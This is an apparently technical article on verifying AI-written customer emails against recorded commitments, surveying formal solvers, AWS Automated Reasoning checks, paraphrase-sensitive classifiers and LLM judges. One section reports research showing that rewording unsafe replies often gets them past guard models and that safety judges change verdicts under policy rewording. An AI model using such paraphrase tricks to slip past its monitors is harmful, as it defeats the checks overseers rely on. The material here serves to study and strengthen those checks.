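A solver works on formulas, so a person or program must first translate the entry and the draft into them, and a mistake in translation can make a correct proof useless. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translation reverses a "greater than" sign. The correct and reversed formulas are both satisfiable, so the solver returns the same verdict for each. If a translation made C1 apply after 31 December instead of before it, draft A would pass with no sign of the error.

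A few examples would expose this mistake. The rule for C1 should reject a price of 43 euros on 1 November and accept it on 1 January. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, checking code may block work only after it has passed all its tests.

Another protection is to have a model translate the same sentence several times. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that repeated translation exposed ambiguity in requirements for medical-device software. With C2, some translations might count the five days from the order and others from the payment. A solver can then look for a case that satisfies one formula but not the other. For example, a customer might order on Monday, pay on Thursday and receive the delivery on Tuesday of the following week. A sales manager can say whether that delivery is late without reading any logic.

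*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that even translations that pass its own check need independent expert review before use in safety-critical work. A price agreement rarely needs that much care, and a person can confirm each entry once, when it is added to the record. Drafts are riskier because a model has to translate each new one, usually within seconds and with nobody reviewing the result.

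### Keeping a set of answers consistent

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested a complete loop of translation, solving and repair. The study measures whether a model's answers to logic questions, called "commitments" in the paper, are consistent with each other. It does not measure whether a model keeps promises to customers.

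Each test begins with a case file, a set of facts and rules about a situation such as scheduling meetings or controlling access to a building. The model then answers roughly five related questions, each by labeling a statement as entailed by the case file, contradicted by it or unknown. In one example, the model gives two answers that might each seem plausible alone but can't both be right. The first is that two meetings can overlap. The later one is that the room's capacity is respected for all overlaps, although these two meetings together would exceed it.

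The program handles each answer in four steps:

1. The model translates its answer into a short formula. "Entailed" produces the statement, "contradicted" produces its negation, and "unknown" produces nothing.
2. The program adds this formula to the case file and the earlier answers, and a solver tests whether everything is still satisfiable. It can reuse work from earlier tests, so it need not start again each time.
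3. If the formulas conflict, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core that names the answers involved.
4. The model reads the core and proposes a repair, which the program accepts only if the solver finds the result satisfiable.

In symbols, with B₀ for the case file and ψₜ for the formula from answer t, the second step is

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ ∧ ψₜ

A repair can change the current answer, weaken its formula or withdraw earlier answers that appear in the core. If several repairs would work, the program chooses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. It breaks ties by keeping the current answer if possible, and then by picking the simplest formula. After two failed attempts, it drops the formula and changes the current answer to "unknown".

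The benchmark has 390 case files in four domains: 120 about relations between things, 100 about time and capacity, 80 about policies, and 90 with information missing. The main measure is the share of question sets in which the answers are jointly consistent with the case file.

| Set-up | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of five models | Average time, relative to no solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 0.56 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
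| Check, with "unknown" after a conflict | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.29 |
| Check, then a retry without the core | not reported | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| Check, then a repair using the core | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.51 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 0.56 to 0.94, is for DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest of the five models. On average, checking alone added 0.32, a simple retry added another 0.04, and the information in the core added a further 0.03. Most of the benefit therefore came from detecting conflicts and giving up the answers that caused them.

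More accurate individual answers did not have the same effect on consistency. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question 20 times and the program took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, but only 63% of the sets were consistent. This took 2.75 times as long as answering once. The full repair loop took 1.55 times as long and reached 85% accuracy.

A commitment check can use only two of the three repairs. The program can't withdraw C1 to allow draft A, because only the customer can release the manufacturer from that commitment. Salla and colleagues also tested a version that could revise only the current answer. It made 0.89 of the sets consistent, slightly less than the 0.91 reached when the program could withdraw earlier answers.

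#### Doubts about the figures

Salla and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how they checked their answer key. They first state that solvers verified all the labels, and repeat this in an appendix table. Elsewhere they explain that solvers verified a sample of 50 case files, and that the labels for the other 340 rest on agreement between three human annotators. The solvers matched the human labels in all 50 cases, which is reassuring, but the discrepancy matters because the benchmark's labels are presented as machine-verified.

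It is also unclear why checking alone did not make every set consistent. An "unknown" answer adds nothing to the formulas, so changing an answer to "unknown" after each conflict should always restore consistency. Salla and colleagues list translation errors, solver timeouts and abandoned repairs among the failures, but they don't show how much of the remaining inconsistency these explain.

Two people judged about 92–93% of a sample of translations correct. The sample size is 100 in the paper's text but 160 in the accompanying table. Salla and colleagues report that every faulty translation in the sample led the program to fall back on "unknown", which they consider safe. It would not be safe for letters to customers, because if the translator fails on draft A and the program records no claim, nothing conflicts with C1 and the letter goes out. A commitment check should instead mark the draft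 as "not checked".

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells this kind of check as part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts a policy made up of logical rules and the variables they use. The service also produces a report that links each rule and variable to sentences in the document and scores how fully and accurately the policy covers the document.

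One of AWS's examples states that a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. In the same notation, a simplified rule for C1 might be:

(=> (and isP20 (<= orderDay 365)) (= unitPrice 40))

or in words: if the product is the P-20 and the order date is no later than day 365 of the year, the unit price is 40 euros. The order date is a day number because the service's variables can be true-or-false values, numbers or choices from a fixed list, but not dates.

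Several language models independently translate each draft and the question it answers into premises and claims. For draft A, the premises are that the product is the P-20 and the order day is 305, and the claim is that the unit price is 43. An SMT solver then compares these with the rules. AWS considers the variable descriptions the most important factor in translating accurately. A good description of "unitPrice" would specify the currency and whether the price includes tax, and list other names for it, such as "piece rate".

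The service uses the share of models that produce equivalent translations as a confidence score. If too few agree, it reports the translation as ambiguous and shows up to two competing interpretations, with scenarios in which they differ. Requiring more agreement makes wrong translations less likely but produces more ambiguous results. Hossain and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so models can still agree on a wrong translation.

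The service has seven possible results. The examples below show the result each draft should produce, not measured results. The last column adapts AWS's advice to a commitment check.

| Result | Meaning | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | the rules prove the claim | draft B | send |
| Invalid | the claim contradicts the rules | draft A | revise |
| Satisfiable | the claim could be true or false under the rules | 43 euros from 1 January | send |
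| Impossible | the premises or the rules contradict each other | a December order while C1 and C4 both apply | correct the record |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations disagree | "the new rate applies from November" | hold and clarify |
| Too complex | the text or policy exceeds the service's limits | a very long letter | split it or hold it |
| No translations | no variables match some or all of the text | draft C, if the policy has no surcharge variable | use another check |

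AWS recommends rewriting a "satisfiable" reply to add the missing conditions, or asking the user about them. This makes sense when the answer should follow from a handbook, but a commitment check can allow such a draft to be sent.

The last result needs the most care. AWS says that "valid" covers only the parts of a text that the variables capture, and advises developers to treat untranslated text as a warning. However, the sample code in its integration guide ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid" when it combines several results into one. An email that confirms the price of 40 euros and adds an energy surcharge could therefore be rated "valid" overall. A builder should check the list of untranslated claims and send them to an LLM judge.

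AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The service supports only US English and can't check a reply while the model is streaming it. It doesn't protect against manipulated input, because it validates whatever text it receives. Source documents can have up to 50,000 characters, and AWS advises keeping each policy to one subject.

This design suits rules that apply to everyone better than promises to individual customers, which may change every week. A separate policy for each customer would be hard to maintain. A builder could instead write one general rule, that the price must equal the agreed price during the agreed period, and supply the customer's price and dates with each draft. The language models would then have to translate these terms correctly every time.

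#### How accurate the service is

AWS, which sells Automated Reasoning checks, claims the service has "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure is a best case for recognising correct replies, and it doesn't show how many incorrect ones the service catches or how many good drafts it holds back.

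According to *VERAFI* (2025), the service implements a method that Bayless and colleagues published in 2025. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that this method achieved a soundness of over 99% in benchmarks, compared with 84.4% for a rival called RefChecker. Soundness here means how well a system avoids approving wrong answers. The method achieves this partly by flagging uncertain translations as ambiguous, which could hold up many harmless letters. The 2026 review takes these figures from the original benchmark, and no independent measurement of the commercial service appears to be available.

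### Checking the decision before writing the letter

A system can avoid translating the draft into logic if it checks the decision before the model writes any prose. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Recall Isn't Enough* for assistants that advise people over a long period. The user first confirms strict constraints, and the system stores them as rules along with their sources. In one invented case about moving for a new job, the user refuses to take on new unsecured debt and has to keep a weekly caregiving commitment.

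The model proposes its advice as a set of fields, including the option it recommends, the rules it used and the evidence for them. Code rejects any proposal that lacks required evidence or breaks a rule, however useful the proposal is. The model writes its reply only from a proposal that passes. If no proposal passes, the system asks for missing information, declines to advise, or asks the user whether to change a constraint.

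For the manufacturer, the model might fill in the product, the order date, a price of 40 euros and a surcharge of zero. Code could compare these fields with C1 directly, and the model would then write the email using them.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 360 synthetic cases with each of three models. It made a commitment in only 49%, 60% and 51% of cases respectively, and none of those commitments failed within the validator's scope. The researchers also applied the same validator to models given the raw history or a longer context, without the system's method of selecting evidence. These versions had no failures either, but made a commitment in only 0.3% to 9.2% of cases.

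Many of the cases called for a question or a refusal, so a commitment rate of about half is better than it seems. In the main experiment, an idealised version that received exactly the right evidence made a commitment in 61% of cases, and the real system did so in 50%. A model that received the full history but had no validator made a commitment in 78% of cases, and 13% of those commitments broke a firm constraint.

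The zero-failure result also depends on the set-up. In a separate run to test the system's components, the full system made commitments in 84% of cases, and 6.3% of these broke a constraint in the answer key. Tang, Zhang and colleagues present this run as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for the main results.

The system also largely ignores anything that nobody has turned into a rule or stored evidence. Its replies reflected only 1.2% of the facts that were in the user's history but missing from the compiled record, compared with 53% for a model that received the raw history. If a promise to the manufacturer's customer is missing from the record, the model writing the email may not receive it either, so that model should be given the recent correspondence as well as the compiled entries.

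The guarantee covers only the fields, because the model can still add something when it turns them into prose. The model might write "The price stays at 40 euros, plus the usual energy supplement" even when the fields correctly give a price of 40 euros and a surcharge of zero. The code checks the fields before the model writes the email, so the system still has to compare the finished email with the record before sending it.

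## When the same promise, or its breach, comes in different words

An email that keeps the unit price at 40 euros and adds "the usual energy supplement" breaks C1 without changing a word of it. Draft B does the reverse, keeping the promise in almost entirely new words. Whether a draft sounds like a commitment and whether it is compatible with that commitment are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

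| | Compatible with C1 | Incompatible with C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording close to C1 | Draft D asks for a release from "40 euros until December". An LLM judge may flag it because it mentions ending the agreement. | Draft A sets the unit price at 43 euros. A similarity score may pass it because most of the wording matches. |
| Wording far from C1 | Draft B says the customer will go on paying 40 euros. A similarity score may flag it because the wording is new. | Draft C adds a surcharge of 3 euros. An inference classifier may call it neutral and pass it. |

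The difference between the rows is a matter of degree. Drafts B and D share about the same number of words with C1. Draft D belongs in the upper row because it repeats the price together with its deadline, and a checker is likely to react to those words.

A similarity score depends mainly on wording, but the verdict depends on whether the reply keeps or breaks the commitment. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an embedding model scored two sentences with almost the same meaning at 0.82, but scored one of them and its negation at 0.94.

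An inference classifier fails on draft C for a different reason. The one-line version of C1 doesn't mention surcharges, so if the classifier receives nothing else, neutral is the correct label for the two sentences.

An LLM judge can handle the surcharge if the entry includes its scope. Its typical error is in the upper left cell, where draft D resembles the hard negatives in Panda's TWIST.

Frias built test pairs on the same grid, with ten pairs in each cell for each of two tasks. Naturally written pairs tend to fill only two of the cells. In Frias's examples, a reversed instruction had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full restatement about 0.06. When Frias compared only these two kinds of pair, 13 of 18 combinations of embedding set-up and task rated every reversal as more similar to the original than every restatement. With all four cells included, the same set-ups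 scored between 0.44 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing.

The best thresholds for closely and distantly worded pairs also differed by 0.11 to 0.56, so no single threshold suits both rows. The collection is small, but a builder who writes examples by hand could easily make the same mistake by collecting many drafts like A and B and few like C and D.

### When the checker flags a compatible paraphrase

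Draft B should pass however the model words it. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, measured how often a paraphrase changes an inference classifier's verdict. They started with sentence pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly. A language model wrote five paraphrases of the second sentence in each pair, and the researchers kept only those that the same classifier judged equivalent to the original in both directions. Two people reviewed 100 of the paraphrases and agreed with the classifier in 99% of cases.

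At least one of the five paraphrases changed the label for 12.9% of pairs from the kind of text the classifiers had trained on, and for 23.7% of pairs from other collections. At least half of these cases remained under a stricter count, which required an entailment to become a contradiction or the reverse but still counted any change for neutral pairs. The classifiers were therefore inconsistent, because they classified two sentences as having the same meaning but labelled them differently against the same premise.

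The chance that any one paraphrase changes the label is lower than these figures, because each pair had five chances to fail. Still, the higher rate on unfamiliar text suggests that a general-purpose classifier may be less consistent across paraphrases when applied to business letters.

In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) made smaller changes. They replaced a word that appeared in both sentences with another that fitted the context, which could change the meaning but kept the relation between the sentences the same. For the manufacturer, this would be like changing "P-20" to "P-30" in both the entry and the draft. A price of 43 euros would still contradict a promise of 40, whichever product it was for.

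The models classified individual variants almost as accurately as the originals. The results were worse when a model had to classify a set share of a problem's variants correctly to get credit for that problem. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about half or less. They had more trouble with changed verbs than with changed nouns or adjectives, and accuracy fell especially steeply for two language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters as the required share rose. A checker that catches one wrong price may therefore miss the same error in a letter about another product.

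### When a breach passes in new words

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) calls a conflict explicit if finding it takes at most one step of inference, and implicit if it takes two or more. Once the product and dates are settled, finding the conflict in draft A takes one step, because 43 euros is a different price from 40. Draft C takes at least two. The checker has to infer that the surcharge raises the cost of a unit to 43 euros, and that C1 covers this cost and not just the invoice's "unit price" line.

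The closest experiment concerns users whose requests conflict with their own earlier requirements. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on a small, hand-built set of conversations in Chinese and English. When the models only had to reply, they tended to follow the new request without mentioning the conflict, and eight of them scored 20% or less. They did better when told to classify each message as an implicit conflict, an explicit revision or normal dialogue, but they still often classified implicit conflicts as normal dialogue.

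A dedicated checker is similar to the models with explicit instructions, so it should catch more than a model that is only trying to write a good reply. But the instruction "look for conflicts" may not be enough for it to catch draft C.

#### Safety labels that change under paraphrase

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which score another model's replies for safety. In one example, a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 out of 1, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the first refusal counted as safe and the second as unsafe.

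Pinneri and Louizos tested six guards from three families. They had a language model paraphrase each reply several times and remove versions it judged to have a different meaning, then counted how many replies had at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label.

| Guard's score for the original reply | Replies with at least one changed label, across the six guards |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or higher) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
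| Uncertain | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or lower) | 36% to 75% |

If a commitment checker behaved the same way, rewording a good draft would rarely cause a false alarm, but rewording a bad one would often get it past the checker. Several of the rates for confidently unsafe replies are round numbers, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests few replies fell into this group.

Some of the label changes may also have been correct. On a separate test of sentence pairs, the model that filtered the paraphrases was right only 64% of the time when it called two sentences equivalent. One of the published examples turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second instruction lets authorised people in and the first doesn't, and a promise to a customer can depend on that kind of difference.

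#### Training a checker to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. The method sets a target score p̂ for each group of paraphrases and reduces the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here pᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase i, and n is the number of paraphrases. When p̂ was the average score, labels changed much less often, but the guards drifted towards labelling everything safe. Accuracy on a separate safety test fell by about one percentage point. Pinneri and Louizos therefore recommend a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target moves down to the 25th percentile, so that those few don't raise the target for a doubtful reply.

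With this target, the average rate of label changes fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, depending on the guard. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points for five of the guards and fell very slightly for the sixth. The results were mixed for styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. All six guards changed fewer of their confident "unsafe" labels, but three changed more of their confident "safe" labels.

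This remedy requires access to the checker's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also makes verdicts consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a checker passes draft C because it treats surcharges as outside C1, training on paraphrases of draft C could teach it to pass all of them.

### When rewording the record changes the verdict

The checker should also return the same verdict if two employees record the same agreement in different words. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a similar test with safety policies. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a six-point policy, and returned "safe" or "unsafe". GPT-5.4-mini rated all 500 records, and the other judges rated 200 to 300.

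A language model rewrote the policy in several ways, three of which should not have affected the verdict: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the strength of the obligation, the behaviour it covered, the exceptions, who had to justify an action, what to do when in doubt, and how serious a risk had to be.

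One clause in the study reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The reworded version puts the exception first, so it permits sharing with verified authorisation and then forbids sharing without it. For the manufacturer, a similar change would turn "The price is 40 euros, except for orders under 100 units" into "Orders under 100 units are exempt from the fixed price. For all other orders, the price is 40 euros."

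Even an identical prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted this noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by a rerun

The table gives the excess for each kind of rewrite, in percentage points. A negative value means the rewrite changed fewer verdicts than a rerun did.

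| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Changed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 9.1%", is DeepSeek-V3.2's result for moved exceptions. Its 95% interval is 3.2% to 14.6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The results also include a larger effect, an excess of 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when sentence structure changed.

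The judges took the policy into account. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". Judges should respond this way, but the weaker ones also changed some verdicts when only the presentation was different.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model tested, changed its verdicts no more often when the policy was rewritten than when the same prompt was rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31% of its changed verdicts came from harmless rewrites of the policy in clear cases. This seems too harsh, since ordinary noise could explain those changes. A builder using such a model should probably worry less about the wording and more about the 6.3% of verdicts that changed between identical runs.

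The choice of judge also depends on the policy it applies. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess under the main policy and the largest under a second policy, so a builder can't rely on a published ranking.

Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and review notes, to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini, which also changed 6.8% of its verdicts on reruns. The judge still needs the history of an agreement, but the prompt should omit details such as the name of the employee who last opened the file.

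The studies by Weng and colleagues and by Pinneri and Louizos tested safety policies, so applying their results to commitments is an inference. A price with an end date leaves less room for interpretation than a ban on "psychological harm", so a commitment checker's verdicts might be more stable. But contracts contain many exceptions, and for three of the five judges, moving exceptions changed more verdicts than either of the other two rewrites.

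Negative wording may also cause errors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation. The audit concerned ethical decisions, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to avoid negatives when recording commitments. C3, for example, is probably safer as "use email for all contact" than as "do not contact the customer by any means other than email".

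### When a draft is too vague to conflict

In October the customer asked about prices for the coming months. Suppose the model drafts "Thank you for your question. We will confirm our prices in due course." A checker that looks only for contradictions will pass this reply, since the manufacturer could still confirm 40 euros. But the reply treats the price as open, although C1 already answers the customer's question for the rest of the year.

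Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the same problem in logic questions. Their "commitment" means how much probability a model places on definite answers, and has nothing to do with promises. They asked each model whether a set of premises supported a statement φ, and then separately whether it supported the opposite, ¬φ. If p is the probability of "yes" in each case, the scores are

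c(φ) = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

v(φ) = max(0, c(φ) − 1)

where c is the commitment score and v measures contradiction. A model that gives both statements a probability of 0.9 has a contradiction score of 0.8. A model that gives both 0.1 has a contradiction score of zero, because it has not endorsed either.

Mohammad and Hasan tested four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 204 problems:

| Model | Problems with a definite answer | Average contradiction score | Accuracy of definite answers |
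|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4% | 0.025 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.9% | 0.166 | 51% |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 0.195 | 57% |
| TinyLlama | 79.4% | 0.698 | 35% |

Ranking the models solely by how little they contradicted themselves would put Qwen2.5-3B first, although it gave a definite answer to only 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama answered most of them but contradicted itself to some degree on every one.

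Declining to answer is sometimes correct, because the premises leave some statements undecided. Mohammad and Hasan present a commitment score of 1 as the ideal for every problem, but for an undecided statement both probabilities should be low. Their breakdown by type of problem is more convincing. It shows that Qwen2.5-3B answered "uncertain" nearly as often when the premises settled the question (94% of true statements and 92% of false ones) as when they didn't (97%).

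These models are far smaller than the ones most companies would use for correspondence, and the test did not involve letters. But any system that never makes a definite statement would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only contradictions.

A second test, in the opposite direction, fixes this. If the customer has asked a question whose answer is in the record, the checker should confirm that the draft gives that answer. The vague reply fails this test and draft B passes. The test has to depend on the customer's question, because otherwise the checker would hold every shipping notice that doesn't mention the price. It should also let the model postpone an answer that isn't in the record, such as the price for next year. The checker then has to make another judgement for each question, and it will raise some extra false alarms when it misreads what the customer wanted to know.

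### Remedies tested on draft C

Other remedies try to remove the effect of wording or give the checker the premise it lacks. The table shows the expected results of applying five of them to draft C, assuming the record starts with only the one-line version of C1. These results have not been measured.

| Remedy | Would it catch draft C? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A canonical form | yes, if the form has a field for the total charge | translating every draft, with possible errors |
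| Stored consequences and examples of breach | yes, if the list covers surcharges | writing the list and agreeing on it |
| Asking whether both undertakings can be carried out | yes, if the question concerns what the customer will pay | a capable model and more computation |
| Voting over several rewordings | probably not, if every rewording leaves the scope open | several calls for each comparison |
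| Asking the customer what the promise means | yes, if the answer is that surcharges are included | delay, and perhaps an unwelcome answer |

#### A canonical form

A canonical form is one standard way of writing every statement of a certain kind. For prices, it might express the surcharge formula as fields for the product, the order date and the total charge per unit before tax and freight. C1 and draft B both give a total of 40 euros, but draft C gives 43, so ordinary code can find the conflict.

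The form also makes an employee's phrasing of the record matter less, because exceptions always appear in the same field. Wording still matters, though, because a model has to translate each draft into the form. For example, "Our prices will reflect energy costs from November" announces a charge without an amount. If the model leaves the amount empty and the code treats this as zero, the draft passes. A draft that mentions a charge but produces no number should therefore count as "not checked".

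A form also leaves out anything its designer did not expect. The manufacturer could keep the total at 40 euros but reduce the pack size, and a form with no quantity field would not record the change. An LLM judge should therefore still read the full draft.

#### Stored consequences and examples of breach

A builder can store the consequences of a promise next to the promise. For C1, the most useful consequence is "The customer pays no more than 40 euros for each P-20, before tax and freight." Examples of breach might include an energy surcharge, a new handling fee and a smaller pack at the same price. Examples of compatible drafts, such as a request for a release and a quotation for January, are just as important because they would help prevent false alarms about draft D and legitimate price changes.

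Draft C matches the first example almost word for word, so even a weak checker has a good chance of catching it. The general rule is more valuable than the examples because the list of examples will never be complete. A checker might also treat the examples as the only possible breaches, so the entry should say that they are illustrations.

A model can suggest ways a company could raise the customer's costs without changing the unit price. A person then has to decide which of these the company's promise rules out, and the customer should confirm the result, as with any other interpretation in the record. The extractor must also keep these examples separate from real promises, so that a sample fee isn't recorded as an agreed charge.

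#### Asking whether both undertakings can be carried out

The checker can also test whether the manufacturer could both keep the old promise and do what the draft announces. This catches conflicts in which neither statement negates the other, such as the plan to ship all of November's orders on the 30th. For draft C, the result depends heavily on how the test question is worded.

*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) describes a principle behind some US court decisions, that readers should treat the provisions of a statute or contract as compatible whenever possible. A judge model that reads draft C in this spirit could reconcile it with C1 by treating the surcharge as a separate charge. The question "Can both statements be true?" almost invites that answer. A better version asks about the outcome:

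> If the manufacturer does what the draft announces, how much will the customer pay in total for one P-20 ordered on 15 November, before tax and freight? Does the commitment allow that amount?

This makes the model calculate 43 euros before it gives a verdict. The verdict still depends on the premise that C1 limits the total, but it is now easy to see that this premise is missing, and the model can answer "cannot tell" instead of passing the draft.

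Models differ widely in how well they recognise that statements cannot all be true. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested ten models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about where places are on a fictional map. The instructions said they could report an inconsistency. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) also found a large gap between models with and without reasoning training. Five models trained only to follow instructions never detected the planted contradiction, and no reasoning model reached 95%. Four models did better when the contradiction appeared near the final question than when it came before the main chain of statements.

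Both studies used artificial puzzles, in which the statements contain everything the model needs. The results support using a reasoning model, asking about the conflict directly, and placing the commitment next to the draft at the end of the prompt. They don't show that a reasoning model will supply the premise about surcharges.

#### Voting over several rewordings

If the verdict depends on the wording, the checker can judge several paraphrases of the entry or the draft and use the majority verdict. Suppose each of three paraphrases produces a wrong verdict 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time.

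For draft C, the errors would probably not be independent. "The unit price stays at 40 euros", "We will keep the unit price at 40 euros" and "There will be no change to the unit price of 40 euros" all leave open whether surcharges can be added, so a classifier that calls draft C neutral for one of them will probably do so for all three. If one version were instead "You will pay 40 euros a unit", it might produce the right verdict, but a majority vote would still follow the other two. Holding the draft if any version conflicts with it would catch this case, but would also raise a 10% false alarm rate to 27% if the errors were independent.

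Each rewording also has to preserve the promise. People can check the rewordings of an entry once, but nobody has time to check several versions of each new draft. Weng and colleagues mention voting over equivalent policies only as future work, so their study doesn't show that it helps.

Voting between different models may correct some errors that recur across rewordings. Weng and colleagues found that, for any two of their judges, the cases in which the verdicts changed overlapped by less than 20%, which suggests that sensitivity to wording varies from model to model. However, Hossain and colleagues found that models often share errors of substance. If the models all make the same mistake about what a "unit price" includes, adding more of them won't help.

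A small test on real drafts can show whether voting is worthwhile. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across paraphrases. If this rate is close to zero in the test, voting adds computation but rarely changes the answer.

Another option is to vote only when the checker is uncertain. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. It tested whether uncertainty measured from a single answer could identify the answers that changed when the question was paraphrased. The measure scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers set aside the most uncertain fifth of the answers, the share that changed fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. A text checker might behave differently,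 and this method would miss draft C whenever the checker is confident that a surcharge is neutral.

#### Asking the other party what was meant

When a promise is ambiguous, a better checker can only guess more accurately what it means. The manufacturer can ask the customer, "Does the price of 40 euros include surcharges, for example for energy?" If the customer says yes and the manufacturer agrees, the answer goes into the entry's scope, which gives the other methods the premise they need to catch draft C.

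The best time to ask how broadly to read the new entry is March, when the two sides confirm it. The question adds one sentence to an email that the manufacturer should be sending anyway. In October, with draft C already written, the same question looks like the start of a negotiation, and the customer has an obvious reason to prefer the broader reading. The sales manager may also remember the conversation differently by then.

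Neither the customer's answer nor the manufacturer's reading automatically binds the other party. If they disagree, the record should contain both interpretations, and the system should pass a person any draft that depends on the difference. The system should not ask the customer about every possible ambiguity, because many questions about a short promise may reasonably make the customer doubt that the manufacturer intends to keep it.

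## Revising a draft that contradicts the record

When the checker finds a conflict, the model has to revise the email. A message like "Your draft conflicts with a commitment" doesn't identify which sentence to change or how, so the checker needs to return more detail. Even with a good report, the new version may be worse than the old one, or may repeat the breach in words that the checker misses.

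### What the checker returns

The email containing draft A thanked the customer, reported that the October order had shipped, announced a price of 43 euros and closed politely. Only one of its four sentences was wrong. A useful report has five parts:

| Part | Content for draft A |
|---|---|
| Conflicting passage | "From 1 November the unit price is 43 euros." |
| Commitment | C1, active: "We will hold the P-20's unit price at 40 euros until 31 December." Covers all charges per unit except tax and freight. |
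| Reason | The customer would pay 43 euros for a P-20 ordered in November or December. The agreement allows 40. |
| Permitted repairs | State the agreed price. Ask for a release only if a sales manager has approved it. Add no price, date or promise that the record doesn't contain. |
| Keep unchanged | The other three sentences, word for word. |

The model can then return this version:

> Thank you for your patience. Your October order left the warehouse this morning. The P-20's unit price stays at 40 euros for all orders placed until 31 December.

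The system checks the whole email again. The email agrees with C1, doesn't suggest a phone call that would break C3, and answers the customer's question for the rest of the year. It leaves out next year because the record has no price for it.

Without the rule against additions, the model could also have removed the conflict by writing "From 1 January the unit price is 43 euros." C1 allows that sentence, but nobody at the manufacturer has decided on that price, and the customer might plan around it.

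If the draft conflicts with several entries, the report should list them all so that one revision can address them. Naming the entries also helps a little. Salla and colleagues found that their solver's repairs did slightly better than plain retries.

### The order of repairs

There are four ways to resolve a conflict, and the system should try them in this order:

1. Change the draft so that it keeps the commitment.
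2. Keep the position, but openly ask the customer for a release.
3. Correct the record, if the record is wrong.
4. Pass the case to a person.

Changing the draft comes first because it requires nothing from the customer and no one's permission. It is the right fix for draft A if the model simply overlooked the agreement.

If the manufacturer needs the higher price, the system can send something like draft D, but a person should make that decision, because asking to be released from a commitment reduces the customer's goodwill even if the customer refuses. The email should state the price that applies in the meantime, for example: "We agreed on 40 euros until 31 December. Our energy costs have risen. Would you accept 43 euros from 1 November? Unless you agree, the price remains 40 euros." Without the last sentence, the customer could think the increase had already been decided.

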